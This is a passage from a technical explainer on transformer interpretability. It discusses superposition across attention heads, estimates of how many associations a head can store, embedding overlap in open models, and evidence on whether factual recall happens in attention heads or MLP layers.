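A critic replied that one head can do the whole task if it has at least four dimensions. The head divides its attention equally between the two signal tokens, and each token's row raises its repeated pair by 3 and its three mixed pairs by 2. For a text with 3 and 4, the average is 2 for 3–4, 1.5 for 3–3 and 4–4, and at most 1 for the other pairs. For a text with two 3s, the pair 3–3 gets 3 and the mixed pairs containing 3 get 2. The critic concluded that the original model showed neither superposition nor polysemanticity, because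 each head was doing roughly half of one job rather than several jobs at once.

One of the model's creators largely agreed. He had worked out the same one-head solution on paper, and he accepted that interference and distributed representation aren't enough for true superposition. He added that two heads could still solve the task when each had only one dimension. Neither head then has enough dimensions to represent each signal token in its own direction, so the heads have to share the work. Two heads also shared the work when each had four or more dimensions, although one head would have been enough. Gradient descent trains both heads at once, and the task doesn't reward leaving one idle, so we can't infer from a shared computation that the model needed more than one head.

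A regression task gives a clearer case of heads sharing a computation because heads are scarce. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer softmax attention on prompts containing example inputs $x_l$ and their outputs $y_l$. The outputs in each prompt followed a different linear rule, plus noise, and the model had to predict the output for a new input $x$. With two heads, it learned a positive head, which attends more to examples similar to $x$, and a negative head, which attends more to dissimilar examples and subtracts their outputs.

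Let $s_l = x_l \cdot x$ be the similarity of example $l$ to the new input, $\bar s$ the average similarity, and $L$ the number of examples. If the attention scores are a small number $\omega$ times the similarities, the positive head gives example $l$ a weight of about $(1 + \omega(s_l - \bar s))/L$. The negative head has a minus sign in place of the plus. Subtracting the negative head's output from the positive head's gives

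$$\frac{2\omega}{L} \sum_l (s_l - \bar s)\, y_l .$$

Up to a constant factor, this is roughly the prediction from fitting a linear rule to the examples with one step of gradient descent. Two heads did better than one because each head's output also contains the plain average of the example outputs, and the subtraction removes that average.

He and colleagues then trained models on several regression tasks at once. Two tasks would need four heads if each used its own pair. When a model had only three, one head served both tasks, taking the negative role in one and the positive role in the other. This fits the strict definition of superposition across heads, and the model learned it with ordinary softmax attention. But the tasks use random numbers, and the heads compute a regression from the prompt rather than look up associations stored in their weights.

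Heads that work together may look imprecise when studied alone. In the small model from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the average attention of second-layer heads to the correct token levelled off at around 0.8. The paper suggests that this may reflect superposition among the heads, based on preliminary evidence from sharpening one head's attention while the others were removed.

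### Giving each computation its own head

If a layer's heads share computations, it might be possible to train a second layer that does the same work without sharing. Mathwin and colleagues designed gated attention blocks for this purpose. A gated block has twice as many heads as the original layer and learns to reproduce the original's outputs. Each head has a gate for every pair of positions. The gate is the product of a number computed at the attending position and another computed at the attended position, limited to the range 0 to 1. The head multiplies its attention weight by the gate, so it moves no information between two positions when their gate is 0.

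Training penalizes the block when several heads have open gates for the same pair of positions. The penalty is based on the sum of the gates' values, each raised to the power 0.6. One fully open gate contributes 1, but two half-open gates contribute $2 \times 0.5^{0.6} \approx 1.32$, so the penalty is lower when the block uses one head. The researchers also fixed the scale of the value and output weights so that training couldn't avoid the penalty by making all the gates tiny and the weights huge.

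The method worked on all the toy models the researchers tried. For the four-head model with five skip-trigrams, the gated block had eight heads, and each skip-trigram had its own head. The researchers could remove any combination of the other heads without changing the prediction for that skip-trigram. They got the same result for two heads with three skip-trigrams, three heads with four, and models whose weights they had set by hand.

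It isn't clear how much the gates contributed. An ordinary layer with eight heads might also have separated the five skip-trigrams, since eight heads are more than enough for five. Mathwin and colleagues did not extensively compare the gated block with an enlarged ordinary layer or with a gated block trained without the penalty. They also knew in advance which skip-trigrams to look for, and their models had no positional embeddings or layer normalization.

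A gated block could also reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method. If the original layer uses the cancelling rule, both heads attend from "in" to itself when "keep" is absent, which the penalty discourages. A block with one head for each skip-trigram would avoid this, but it would replace one rule with a list of cases. Its heads would be easy to label, but the labels would misdescribe the original layer.

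The penalty also doesn't cover all sharing. It applies only when heads attend between the same two positions, so it doesn't necessarily separate heads that attend to different signal tokens, as in the pair-naming model. One reader described a case in which even heads attending to the same token would still share computations. In it, three tasks each require copying more information from a token than one head can carry. With three heads, the tasks could use heads 1 and 2, heads 2 and 3, and heads 3 and 1. Six heads could give each task its own pair, but training the gated block would not favor that arrangement, since two gates are open for every task either way.

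## How many associations one head can hold

Whether heads need to share work depends partly on how much one head can hold. A head with 64 dimensions has room for 64 associations at right angles to one another. It can hold thousands if the right token only has to score higher than every other token, but the known guarantees cover far fewer if the head has to produce exact probabilities.

### Rank and lead

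On Wong's circle, a table of rank two gives the right top output for any number of tokens. With $N$ evenly spaced tokens, the right output scores 1 and its two neighbours score $\cos(2\pi/N)$, so the right answer leads by

$$1 - \cos(2\pi/N) .$$

The correct token's score leads the next highest by 0.29 with 8 tokens and by 0.002 with 100. With all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary, the lead would be about eight billionths. Every answer would still be correct, but a tiny disturbance in the scores would be enough to change it.

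A model could enlarge the lead by multiplying all the scores by a constant before the softmax. To give the right token a probability of one half, the constant must be about 3 for 8 tokens and about 400 for 100 tokens. Wong proves that a large enough constant always exists, but notes that the proof assumes unlimited numerical precision. The constant would also multiply any error in the vector that the head reads.

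More dimensions help a great deal. In 64 dimensions, we can place 128 tokens in 64 pairs, with the two tokens of each pair pointing in opposite directions and the pairs at right angles. The right output scores 1, its opposite scores −1 and all the others score 0. The right output therefore still leads by 1, even though the head holds twice as many associations as it has dimensions. With more than 128 tokens, some wrong outputs must get a positive score.

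### An estimate for random directions

These arrangements require us to choose every token's direction to suit one head. In a real model, all the heads and MLP layers share the same embeddings, so it is more realistic to assume random directions and ask how many pairs a head can store despite the interference.

Suppose that a head stores $N$ pairs as a sum of outer products. Each input token $x$ has a unit vector $z_x$ in the head's space of $d_h$ dimensions, and each output token $y$ has a unit vector $u_y$ in the residual stream, which has $d$ dimensions. If $f(x)$ is the output that belongs to $x$, the head's contribution to the score of $y$ when it attends to $x$ is

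$$\sum_{x'} (z_{x'} \cdot z_x)\,(u_{f(x')} \cdot u_y) .$$

The right output gets 1 from its own pair. A token that is nobody's stored output gets only accidental overlaps. Two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each term is about $1/\sqrt{d\,d_h}$ in size, with a random sign. The sum of $N$ such terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N/(d\,d_h)}$. The right output must beat every other token in the vocabulary, and the largest of $V$ random scores is at most about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ standard deviations. Setting that value equal to 1 gives

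$$N \approx \frac{d\,d_h}{2 \ln V} .$$

For GPT-2 small, $d\,d_h$ is 768 × 64 = 49,152 and $\ln V$ is 10.8, so the estimate is about 2,270 pairs per head. That is 35 times the head's dimension, though less than 5% of the vocabulary.

The estimate assumes that all the directions are random and independent, all the pairs have the same strength, and no two inputs share an output. It also assumes that the head gives all its attention to one token, and that the vector there contains only that token's direction, without position or context. Nothing else in the model is assumed to add to the scores, and no normalization or MLP layer to change them afterwards. Finally, the estimate assumes that the weights learned in training are just a sum of outer products.

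The formula also leaves out two sources of error. The right output's score varies, because the same accidental overlaps can lower it. A rival that is also a stored output gets an additional term from its own pair, typically 1/8 in a 64-dimensional head. If we include both and treat the scores as normally distributed, the right token scores highest only about 60% of the time with 2,270 pairs. To get 99% right, the head can hold about 900 pairs. That is closer to what we would ordinarily call storage than 2,270, which is a break-even point.

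Capacity depends heavily on the assumption that no two inputs share an output. Suppose 5,000 unrelated words each belong to one of two classes, and the head has to write the class. The wrong class's score now includes terms from 2,500 stored words instead of one. At 1/8 each, with random signs, these terms add up to about 6, against a signal of 1. A better rule than adding up outer products would not help much, because the choice depends only on the difference between the two classes' scores, which is the dot product of the word's vector with a single list of 768 numbers. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can fall to as little as $d$ in such cases. A head can therefore store more country–capital pairs than country–continent pairs if the countries' directions are random. If countries on the same continent already have similar directions, the continents become easy to store.

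### What the theorems count

Nichani and colleagues prove a version of the estimate. With random embeddings and a different output for each input, a matrix of rank $m$ in $d$ dimensions can give the correct output the highest score for all $N$ inputs if $m\,d$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\ln N$. The theorem doesn't specify the power or the constant factor, so it confirms how capacity grows but not the figure of 2,270. In their experiments, full square matrices trained to map each token to itself needed a number of weights proportional to $N \log N$.

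They also prove an upper limit on how many pairs a memory can store. Picking one token at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits of information, and a memory needs at least that many bits for every pair it stores perfectly. Storing 2,270 pairs takes at least 35,000 bits or so, which is about a third of a bit for each of the head's 98,304 value and output weights. The limit therefore allows for arrangements that store more pairs than a sum of random outer products.

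Another of their theorems concerns facts with a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital". The head's row for "France" raises the score of every answer connected with France, including Paris and the euro, and the row for "capital" raises the score of every capital, so only Paris gets both contributions. Each head stores at most about $d_h$ tokens in this way, but each token can have up to about $d$ answers, so the number of links is again about $d\,d_h$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

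The number of facts can be much larger than the number of tokens. A layer the size of those in GPT-2 small has 768 head dimensions in total. If we ignore the logarithms, this is more than enough for 300 subjects and 100 relations, which can form up to 30,000 facts. The proof assumes that different relations never share an answer.

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, count whole texts instead of single tokens. They prove that one attention layer with $H$ heads can memorize the continuations of at least $H d_h + d$ texts of any length. At GPT-2 small's size, this lower bound is 12 × 64 + 768 = 1,536 texts for the whole layer, fewer than the 2,270 pairs we estimated for one head.

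The number is so low because the proof fixes the whole output vector for each text. For each text, the 12 heads together produce 768 numbers, and the current token supplies another 768 through the residual stream. If these lists of 1,536 numbers are linearly independent, we can solve a system of linear equations for output weights that send each text to any chosen vector in the stream. Most of the proof shows that suitable attention weights make the lists independent. Choosing a vector fixes 768 numbers for every text, but making "Paris" the top output only requires its score to be higher than the others, and many vectors satisfy that.

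In return, the theorem guarantees that when a text has several acceptable continuations, the layer reproduces their probabilities, not just the top output, as closely as a 768-dimensional stream allows. To match every possible set of probabilities exactly, a transformer's stream needs at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, minus one. Dana and colleagues show that two dimensions are enough for the final vectors if each text has a single correct continuation, for the same reason that the circle works.

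*Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis, 2023) proves an earlier, more restrictive result, that a layer can exactly fit at least $H(\min(n, d_h) - 1) + 1$ examples, where $n$ is the number of tokens in each text. Each example's target is a list of arbitrary real numbers, with at most 64 numbers at GPT-2 small's head size. In the proof, each head fits a separate group of examples, and a sharp softmax keeps it from interfering with the other groups.

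With 12 heads and texts of at least 64 tokens, the formula gives 757 examples. With texts of five tokens, such as "The capital of France is", it gives only 49. Even that number does not apply to the first layer of GPT-2, because the theorem requires any $n$ of the query vectors to be linearly independent. Prompts about different countries all end in "is" at the same position, so their query vectors are identical in that layer. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this assumption on image models and found that it held after a single attention layer.

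The results give different numbers because they count different things:

| Result | What the model stores | When it succeeds | Number at GPT-2 small's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for random directions | One token to one token | Right token ranks first | 2,270 per head at break-even, 900 at 99% |
| Nichani and colleagues | One token to one token | Right token ranks first for every pair | 49,152 per head, divided by unknown logarithmic factors |
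| Dana and colleagues | A whole text to its continuations | Probabilities as close as the stream allows | At least 1,536 per layer |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | A whole text to a list of numbers | Exact match | At least 757 per layer |

The last two numbers are guarantees, and a trained layer can exceed them. Dana and colleagues trained one-layer models on all 2,500 two-token texts from a vocabulary of 50, each with one correct continuation. For a model with 20 heads, where the heads and the stream each have 10 dimensions, their theorem guarantees that it can memorize at least 210 texts. The trained models memorized more than that, and the number grew with the square of the head dimension. The guarantee grows only in proportion to the head dimension, as does the estimate for random directions when the stream's size is fixed, so neither explains the quadratic growth.

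### Facts that share a pattern

Wong proposes to measure a set of facts by its tensor rank, which, unlike a simple count, takes into account the patterns the facts share. The facts form a three-way table of subjects, relations and answers, with a 1 for every true fact and a 0 elsewhere. In the simplest kind of table, each subject, relation and answer has a weight, and each entry is the product of its three weights. The tensor rank is the smallest number of such tables that add up to the table of facts.

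Three simple tables are enough to produce all six facts about Astrid, Bernard and Colin:

| Subjects | Relations | Contribution to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid and Bernard | born_in and lives_in | Singapore +1 |
| Colin | born_in and lives_in | Malaysia +1 |
| Astrid | lives_in | Malaysia +1, Singapore −1 |

The first two tables record where each person was born, which would be enough if everyone had stayed in their country of birth. The third corrects for Astrid's move to another country.

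An attention layer also defines a three-way table, with a logit for each combination of subject, relation and answer. For a layer with $H$ heads and $R$ relations, Wong proves that the rank of this table is at most $d + H d_h R$. The bound depends on $R$ because attention can mix the same OV rows in different proportions for each relation. At GPT-2 small's size and with 20 relations, the limit is 16,128. Wong also uses a lower estimate of $d + H d_h$, which is 1,536, but this is an assumption about what training tends to produce. The same expression happens to appear in Dana and colleagues' theorem.

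A layer whose rank is lower than that of the facts can't reproduce their table exactly, but it may still rank every right answer first. Wong tested how much this matters by training very small layers, with at most six dimensions and four heads, on random databases of up to 200 facts. He trained 3,947 pairs of a layer and a database. When the right answer only had to rank first, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorize databases with a rank of about 80. (Tensor rank is hard to compute, so the databases' ranks are upper bounds.)

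With stricter rules, the same layers did much worse. When the right answer needed a probability of at least 0.75, a layer could memorize databases with three to four times its own rank. At 0.95, the factor was between one and two, and at 0.99, the layers failed even on databases of lower rank than their own. Longer training might have improved the results at 0.99, since Wong stopped after at most 2,000 passes through the data. Still, the measured capacity of this one set of models depended strongly on the rule for success.

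The formulas for a layer's rank contain the dimension of the OV circuit but not that of the QK circuit. Wong therefore predicted that moving dimensions from the queries and keys to the values would let a layer store more facts without additional weights. Experiments with a required probability of 0.95 supported this prediction. Among layers with the same total of QK and OV dimensions, average accuracy rose as the OV share of the total increased. In layers with few OV dimensions, however, adding QK dimensions also raised accuracy, which the theory does not explain.

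This test made the QK circuit's task unusually easy, because every input had just two tokens, a subject and a relation, and both were relevant. A language model, by contrast, has to find the relevant token among hundreds of others.

### Limits on where a head can attend

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many links between tokens a layer's QK circuits can store. Each link specifies that one token should attend to another, and the set of links can be arbitrary. For any selection of tokens that appears in a text, the layer must attend along the stored links and no others. Adler measures the layer's size by its total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the key dimension of each. In GPT-2 small, $D_K$ is 768.

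A counting argument gives a lower limit. The layer must be able to represent every possible list of $L$ links among $m$ tokens. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of different lists requires $D_K$ to be at least proportional to

$$\frac{L}{d}\,\log\frac{m^2}{L} .$$

The number of weights in the QK circuits is proportional to $d\,D_K$, so they also need a roughly constant number of weights per link, up to logarithmic factors.

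Adler also constructs weights that come close to this limit when each token has a single target. Every token gets a random string of +1s and −1s as its signature. A token's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its target. With signatures of length 20, the right key scores 20 and a wrong one typically scores between −5 and 5. A whole vocabulary needs longer signatures, but their length only has to grow with the logarithm of $m$.

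In this construction, when there are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, the head can identify the token it is reading only approximately, so its query contains traces of other tokens' signatures. This noise grows with the number of tokens the head serves. A single head serving all $m$ tokens needs a key dimension proportional to $(m/d)^2 \log m$, while many small heads, each serving $d$ tokens, need only $(m/d) \log m$ in total. For 6,144 tokens in 768 dimensions, the single head would need about eight times as many dimensions as the small heads combined, ignoring constant factors. Adler does not rule out a better design for the single head.

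Trained models followed the prediction closely. In simplified layers where only the head with the highest score counts, the smallest sufficient key dimension was about $1.19\,(m \log m)/d$. If we extend this formula to the size of GPT-2 small, a layer could store tens of thousands of links, similar to the 27,000 pairs that 12 OV circuits could store at the break-even point. This extrapolates well beyond the sizes tested, and layers with an ordinary softmax needed a larger key dimension.

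Adler also tested a complete transformer block, using GPT-2's embeddings and keeping them fixed. The model had to learn a random partner for each of 6,144 common tokens. At test time, it saw one token and 16 pairs of other tokens, and had to find the pair containing the token's partner and name the other token in that pair. With two or more heads, accuracy rose smoothly with the total key dimension and began to level off around 512. With one head and a key dimension of 256 or more, many runs failed completely and the others stopped improving at about 81% accuracy. The input encoded each pair as a single vector, so the extra heads can't have helped by attending to several places at once.

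Dana and colleagues' proof works with QK circuits of rank one because it only requires the attention weights to differ enough between texts for the linear equations to have a solution. As with the circle, a solution can exist without being robust. Adler requires the right token to stand out by a clear margin from whatever else is in the text, so the QK circuit needs much more capacity.

For factual recall, the QK limit depends on how much the relevant tokens have in common. In the capital-city prompts, the attending token is always "is", and it must attend to a country. If all countries share a direction in the residual stream, a single dimension of the QK circuit is enough for all two hundred. But if a head must pick out an arbitrary set of tokens, the attending token's query gives one fixed list of 768 numbers, and the dot product with this list has to separate the set from all other tokens.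 Nichani and colleagues conclude that the size of such a set is at most $d$ divided by a power of a logarithm. The OV circuit could store more associations than that, but the head couldn't reliably attend to their source tokens.

Adler cautions that limits on links between tokens do not directly imply limits on memorized texts. The two kinds of results therefore can't be combined into a single figure for the head's capacity.

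### Whether real embeddings are nearly orthogonal

Most of these estimates assume random embeddings. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compares the token embeddings of 45 open models, from Gemma 3 270M to Llama 3.1 405B. For each model, it computes the cosine between every two embeddings and, as a rule of thumb, sets the threshold for incidental overlap at two standard deviations above the mean. Pairs of related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", tend to lie above this threshold.

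The models fall into two groups. In 31 of them, the threshold is below 0.1, and Guha describes their embeddings as nearly orthogonal. In the other 14, it is above 0.2. We can compare these values with those for random vectors, which have a mean cosine of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$:

| Model | Dimensions | Measured threshold | Threshold for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
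| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.040 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 |

Even the nearly orthogonal models have more overlap than random vectors would. Guha finds that larger models in this group tend to have lower thresholds and suggests that they reduce interference rather than make more room for features. But random vectors also overlap less as the number of dimensions grows, and relative to them, Llama 3.1 405B has more overlap than Phi 2.

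In the estimate for random directions, the number of pairs a head can hold is inversely proportional to the square of the typical overlap between output vectors, because the noise depends on that overlap. If outputs overlap twice as much as random vectors, as the embeddings of Llama 2 7B do, the estimate falls to a quarter. For GPT-2 small, doubling the overlap would reduce the estimate at the break-even point from 2,270 pairs to about 570, and a typical overlap of 0.1 would reduce it to about 300.

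These figures are only illustrations, because GPT-2 is not among the survey's 45 models. Its token vectors may overlap more than random vectors do, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, as do nearly all the models in the high-overlap group. For models with separate matrices, the survey's thresholds describe the embeddings, while a head's direct effect on the logits depends on the unembedding. In these models, a token's embedding and unembedding are largely orthogonal to each other.

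A model with a high threshold may still have room for many associations. In the high-overlap group, the average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which suggests that the embeddings share a common direction. If all output vectors contain the same component, it raises or lowers every logit equally and leaves their order unchanged. On the input side, a head can ignore a common component by giving up one dimension. The overlap that remains after subtracting the average vector would better indicate interference, but Guha does not report it.

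Related tokens are a more serious problem, because no single subtraction removes what they share. Suppose that any two countries in the head's space, and any two capitals in the residual stream, overlap by 0.5. The right capital's score then exceeds another capital's by only (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 instead of 1. Interference from unrelated pairs in the same head also affects this difference less, but only falls to about 0.7 of its former size. The head could therefore hold only about an eighth as many unrelated pairs before this interference caused the same number of errors. Training could compensate by strengthening the directions in which the countries differ.

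Training can also find better arrangements than random ones. Guha started with random vectors and adjusted them to reduce the largest overlap between any two. According to formulas fitted to such experiments, the largest overlap among 2,270 vectors in 64 dimensions is about 0.6 for random vectors and 0.27 for optimized ones. A head that learned such an arrangement would avoid its worst confusions between stored pairs. But the accumulated noise from all the other pairs would hardly change, because it depends on the average squared overlap. With so many more vectors than dimensions, that average can't fall much below 1/64, its value for random vectors.

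Guha argues from a misleading comparison that trained embeddings pack far better than random vectors. The formula for random vectors allows only 277 directions at Llama 2 7B's threshold of 0.065, while the model has 32,000 tokens. But the formula requires every pair of vectors to lie below the threshold, and the model's threshold leaves some pairs above it. By the survey's measure, 32,000 random vectors would have a threshold of 0.031, lower than the model's.

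Using the optimized vectors, Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million nearly orthogonal directions. The simpler of the two fitted formulas also fits the experiments well, but it would give about 2 billion. Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and that they describe what could fit into the space, not what a model has learned. They also apply to the whole residual stream, and a head reads only a small part of it. The overlap between value vectors inside GPT-2 small's heads would settle how far the estimate of 2,270 applies to that model, but the survey did not measure it.

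## Whether facts are stored in heads or in MLP layers

A head may have the capacity to store hundreds of associations without storing any. On the associative-memory view, an OV circuit stores the link between France and Paris. The main rival account is that the link is stored in the MLP layers, which have about twice as many weights as the heads in a standard transformer. On that account, an MLP layer adds the information that the capital is Paris to the residual stream at "France", and a head later copies it to the end of the sentence. Under either account, a head would attend to "France" and raise the logit of Paris, so observing this does not show where the link is stored.

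### Tracing a fact through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the experiment behind the MLP account. The experiment runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and records every internal vector. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". The third adds noise again but restores one recorded vector, at one position and layer, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carries information that the model uses to answer.

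They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring what the MLP layers had added brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention.

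A vector restored in an early layer could help because it already contains the answer, or because later layers compute the answer from it. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values and restored vectors as before. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring them in higher layers helped almost as much as it had. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference between layers. The MLP layers in between therefore add something necessary for producing the answer.

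Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a subject and output memorized properties of it, which attention in higher layers copies to the last token. They treated the second matrix of an MLP layer as the same kind of outer-product memory that other researchers see in heads, and they could change a model's answer by adding a single outer product to that matrix. But later work changed facts by editing weights in places where methods for locating facts had not found them, as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* points out, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

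Causal tracing also does not settle the second half of the proposal. The 1.6-point figure covers what heads write at the subject's position. A head that stores the link from France to Paris would write at the end of the prompt, where Meng and colleagues found that attention did matter. Their experiment does not show whether those heads store the link or just copy the answer.

### What attention takes from the subject

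Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined this later step in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. In their first experiment, they blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions by setting the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. They did this in a window of nine layers at a time for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J.

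Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to facts, because these models depend heavily on the first position whatever token is there. When the researchers left attention to the first position intact, blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%.

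They then looked at what the subject's position contains when attention reads it. Applying the unembedding to the residual stream at the last token of "Iron Man", for example, gives words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They took the top 50 tokens for each subject and measured what share occurred in Wikipedia passages about it. This share approached 50% in the upper layers. Most of this information comes from MLP layers. When they cancelled the MLP outputs in ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88%, while cancelling the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with what Meng and colleagues found by a different method.

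At the end of the prompt, however, attention supplied the answer more often than the MLP layers did. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token of one layer's attention output was the token that the model finally predicted:

| Measurement | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an extraction by attention in at least one layer | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The same, with attention to the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
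| Prompts with an extraction by an MLP layer | 31.3% | 41% |

Blocking the subject did not remove all the extractions. In some prompts, the relation may be enough to suggest the answer, and in others, earlier layers may already have moved information about the subject to another position.

When the researchers applied the unembedding to the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, and the attention output moved it to first place. They correctly conclude that attention plays a substantial part in selecting the answer. But an answer can be present in the residual stream along directions that the unembedding does not read, so a low rank does not show whether the head stores the fact or decodes it.

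### Answers that add up

The models in these experiments may not retrieve a fact in one step. Chughtai and colleagues studied 106 prompts about ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found that several components each contribute to the right answer through a different mechanism, and that the model produces this answer because the contributions add up.

Their method divides a head's output among the tokens it attends to. The head's output is already a weighted sum over positions, so we can take the terms one at a time. If position $i$ attends to position $j$ with weight $A_{ij}$, the direct contribution of token $j$ to the logit of token $y$ is

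$$\frac{A_{ij}}{s}\; u_y^\top W_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the normalized stream at position $j$, $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of $y$, and $s$ is the divisor in the final normalization, which the method holds fixed. Adding these terms over all positions gives the head's whole direct contribution. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", we can then ask how much of a head's support for "Italy" comes from "Colosseum" and how much from "country".

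For each relation, Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's tokens do. If the reverse is true, they call it a relation head, and they call the remaining heads mixed. The researchers admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads write the same properties regardless of which property would complete the prompt. One of them still raises the logit for "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the logits of many possible answers, such as country names, mostly independently of the subject. The MLP layers at the last position behave similarly. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, their strongest outputs include "Niger" and "Georgia", and they don't raise "France" more than other countries.

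Mixed heads combine both kinds of contribution. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head L22H15 attends to both the subject and the relation. The relation's tokens contribute 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball", so "games" would score higher if the head attended only to those tokens. The subject's tokens add 0.40 to "basketball", which raises its total to 1.43, compared with 1.35 for "games".

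The attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues adds contributions from the subject and the relation in the same way. A head in such a model can store the link from Jordan to basketball without storing any information about which relation the prompt contains.

Across the data set, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, after Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that suppress the answer. They also removed each group's direct path to the logits and measured how much the model's loss rose:

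| Prompt | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plays the sport of" | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| "is in the country of" | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| "has the capital city of" | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Every group matters, but none matters most for all four relations. These figures also cannot show where the model stores facts, because they measure only what each component writes directly to the logits. If an MLP layer added "basketball" to the residual stream at "Jordan", a head would have to carry that information to the last position, and the effect would be counted in the head's figure instead of the MLP layer's.

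### A head that only translates

Nearly all the evidence that attention heads store facts is also consistent with MLP layers storing them. A head that outputs "Paris" when it attends to "France" may store the pair, or it may translate a direction that an earlier MLP layer wrote at that position. For instance, L9H8 in GPT-2 small can turn the residual stream at a country's position into the capital, but nine earlier layers have already written to that stream.

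We can separate the possibilities on paper. The stream at "France" is the sum of the token's embedding $e$, the outputs $m_k$ of earlier MLP layers, and the outputs $a_k$ of earlier attention layers. (We can add the position vector to $e$.) Apart from the scale factor in normalization, the head's contribution to Paris is

$$u_{\text{Paris}}^\top W_{OV}\, e \;+\; \sum_k u_{\text{Paris}}^\top W_{OV}\, m_k \;+\; \sum_k u_{\text{Paris}}^\top W_{OV}\, a_k .$$

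If the first term dominates, the link from the token "France" to "Paris" is stored in the head's table. If the second dominates, the head depends on an MLP layer's output, and the fact may be stored in that layer.

Even then, the MLP layer need not have stored the fact. The name "Michael Jordan" has two tokens, and " Jordan" alone could be a country. An earlier layer has to combine them before anything can look up the person. It may write only who the subject is, leaving the head to supply the sport. The MLP output would then dominate the formula although the fact is in the head. Three arrangements are therefore possible, and they respond differently to experiments:

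| Experiment | Head stores the fact for the token | MLP layer stores the fact, head passes it on | MLP layer identifies the subject, head stores the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Replace the MLP outputs at the subject by their average | Answer kept | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Learn a direction for "basketball" from some players' vectors and test it on others | Fails | Works | Fails |

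The last row assumes that nothing else about the players reveals their sport. In practice, names and embeddings hint at it, so the direction would need to predict the sport much better from the residual stream in the middle layers than from the embeddings.

Geva and colleagues came closest to measuring the first term. For each extraction, they looked up the subject's tokens in individual heads' $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ tables and checked whether the answer was among the ten highest entries. They found at least one head that met this condition for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches came from 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

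Some of these links look like real stored associations. In one head, the row for "ito", the last token of the baseball pitcher Barry Zito's name, includes "Baseball", "MLB" and "pitcher". In another, the row for "iPod" includes "Apple". GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so a three-token subject gives 75 lists of ten tokens in each layer. If those lists were random, they would include the answer about 1.5% of the time.

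Chance is too weak a comparison, however, because a head that merely copies would also give many pairs of related words. Geva and colleagues found seven heads that each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts. They call these heads "knowledge hubs" and report that their largest entries cover hundreds of associations, such as "Finnish" to "Finland", "Chicago" to "Illinois" and even "Spanish" to "Spanish". They did not compare the hubs with a copying matrix of the same rank.

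The match rate could also be too low, because when the model runs, a head reads the residual stream at its own layer, which may represent the subject quite differently from the embedding. A head might store a fact about "Michael Jordan" that no row for a single token would reveal. So the remaining 60% to 70% of extractions may involve facts in MLP layers, or facts in heads that the test cannot detect.

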